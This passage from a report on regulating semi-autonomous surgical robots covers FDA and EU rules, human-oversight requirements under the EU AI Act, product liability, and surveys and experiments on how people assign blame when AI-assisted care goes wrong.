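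The boundary between teleoperation and autonomy is hard to draw. A robot like STAR stitches by itself under a surgeon's supervision, so it seems to fit both categories. Advocates of supervised autonomy describe it as a modest extension of today's consoles. A manufacturer would like the FDA to agree, because it could then plausibly compare its robot with an existing console, but the agency has chosen to discuss autonomy separately.

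The FDA also has general guidance on human factors testing. In 2022 it issued a draft on what manufacturers should submit, and in July 2026 it held a public meeting on the final version. Its human factors work focuses mainly on critical tasks, those in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm. Taking over from a robot halfway through a cut is surely one. If the FDA applied this idea consistently, manufacturers of autonomous robots would have to show that typical surgeons can take over safely, which engineering teams now rarely test.

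*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from the regulatory professional society RAPS, reports that industry and patient groups have asked for changes to the FDA's draft guidance. They want the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance and answer questions about animal tests and simulation. The question about simulation matters most for autonomy, because animal tests are unlikely to provide enough operations and companies will want to count simulated ones as evidence.

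Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

### The December workshop and what autonomy adds

The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the workshop was meant to gather input from manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to help evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc's preview lists the topics as terminology, technical questions, likely benefits and risks, and future policy, including for robots still in development.

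The programme covered terminology, which is significant given how inconsistently researchers use the levels of autonomy. A rule for "autonomous" robots would cover very different machines depending on whose scale the agency adopted.

The FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. The FDA's discussion paper for a similar workshop in 2015 noted that no robot then on the market carried out minimally invasive tasks autonomously (FDA, 2015). Eleven years passed between that workshop and the first draft guidance on ordinary console robots, so manufacturers may wait some time for rules on autonomous ones. Meanwhile, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which is part of the same government department, announced in August that it would spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous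 surgical robots, including robots for treating strokes.

A separate FDA paper, which asked for comments in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI (software that produces new output such as text or images), may indicate how the agency thinks about autonomy. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper ranks risk by how strongly the software directs the user or acts by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. On this ranking, an automatic surgical camera would score high on acting by itself and fairly low on harm. A suggested cutting line would score lower on the first factor and high on the second, and a robot that makes the cut would score high on both.

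Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked whether fewer opportunities for human review should mean more oversight. The comment period closed on 19 October (FDA, 2026).

That question is based on the assumption that human review makes a device safer, and so is American law. Software that advises clinicians can fall outside FDA regulation if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Another is that the software doesn't process medical images, so software that uses the surgical camera picture stays regulated. But the experiments on surgeons, radiologists and pathologists suggest that the opportunity to review advice is a weak reason to regulate the software less.

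Remote surgery also raises questions that the FDA may not be able to answer. In March 2026 a panel of the Society of Robotic Surgery (2026) asked which aspects of telesurgery are device issues and which belong to infrastructure, licensing, payment, liability or hospital credentialing. The society's *Regulatory Session* (2026) lists liability in cross-border operations as a topic for regulators. If a failed connection causes a surgeon in one country to injure a patient in another, the patient may have to choose whether to hold the surgeon, either of two hospitals, the manufacturer or a telecommunications company responsible, under two legal systems.

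### European rules

In the European Union, a surgical robot must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021. Devices with certificates under the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if they meet certain conditions. Independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency like the FDA, check the riskier devices. The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error and to take account of users' knowledge, experience and training.

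Autonomy can also raise a device's class in Europe. Rule 22 of the regulation puts a device in Class III, the strictest, if it treats the patient and has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines that treatment. The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. A console that copies the surgeon's hand movements has no such function, but a robot that finds and seals a bleeding vessel may well have one. A manufacturer could still argue that locating blood in a picture isn't diagnosis.

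The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds requirements for robots that contain AI. It counts AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. A robot without AI, however complicated its software, falls outside the Act. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to:

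- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

This is a more demanding version of claim 4 than advocates of surgical autonomy usually give, because the developer has to make supervision possible. Hospitals have to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manufacturer whose robot moved too fast to stop, or whose stop button left an artery half closed, would struggle to show that it had complied. The weak point is automation bias, since knowing about it doesn't free a person from it. The Act doesn't set a share of errors that a supervisor must be able to catch, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement with a warning in the training course.

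As adopted, the EU AI Act would apply its high-risk requirements to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027, a year after most of its other provisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would reach them only through later rules for the sector. Manufacturers had wanted this change because their devices already undergo one assessment.

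Compensation follows separate legislation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, as long as the patient shows it was likely. This would help in the cases of the half-and-half blend and the blood vessel, where the evidence was inside the software. The Commission has dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have eased claims against careless users of AI as well as its developers. An injured European patient will therefore probably have an easier case against the robot's manufacturer than against the surgeon who supervised it, while a US patient injured by a Class III robot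 would probably have an easier case against the surgeon.

### What patients and doctors say

Surveys give a less consistent picture than the law, partly because respondents often misunderstand what today's robots do. *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Medicine* (Stai, Heller and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 264 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair. It found that 55% said they were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery, and 88% believed that partly autonomous surgery was already happening. The paper counted that belief as a mistake, but it is defensible, because robots had been milling bone and cutting prostate tissue under supervision for years. The sample was also unusual, since 69% had a university degree and most came from the upper Midwest.

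In a much larger survey in December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about a technology further from current practice, AI-driven robots that could complete surgery without a human surgeon's control. Of these, 40% said they would want such robots used in their own surgery, and 59% said they would not. Nobody in the debate over supervised autonomy proposes full autonomy for the near future, so the 59% were not necessarily rejecting a robot that places stitches while a surgeon watches. Both surveys also predate most of the recent progress in AI, and opinion may have shifted since.

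Khullar, Casalino and colleagues (2021), in *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*, asked the public and doctors who should be liable for an error in care that a doctor delivers with AI. The public was more likely than doctors to hold the doctor liable.

| Who should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The company that sold the AI | 32.9% | 43.8% |
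| The health care organisation | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Each column adds up to more than 100%, so respondents could name more than one party. A majority of physicians accepted claim 5 even though it counts against them, but they were also more willing than the public to share liability with the company and the hospital. The questions were about medical AI in general, so a surgeon thinking about a robot that moves by itself might answer differently from a physician thinking about a diagnostic program.

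People's abstract opinions matter less to a surgeon than how a jury would react to a particular case. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI advised a physician on treatment and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who followed it were judged more favorably than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave standard care instead gained no comparable protection.

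A surgeon who expected jurors to judge an injury more harshly if it followed an override than if it followed approval of the robot's action would have a reason to let the robot continue with any step that looked routine. Such a surgeon would override fewer of the robot's correct actions but also catch fewer of its mistakes. The threat of liability, which should make supervisors more vigilant, might therefore make them more compliant when the robot's mistake looks ordinary.

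An experiment on cars comes closest to testing Elish's idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants judged crashes in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they put less of the blame on the machine. Under supervised autonomy, a robot's error usually reaches the patient only if the surgeon also fails to stop it, so most robot errors that injure someone would involve errors by both.
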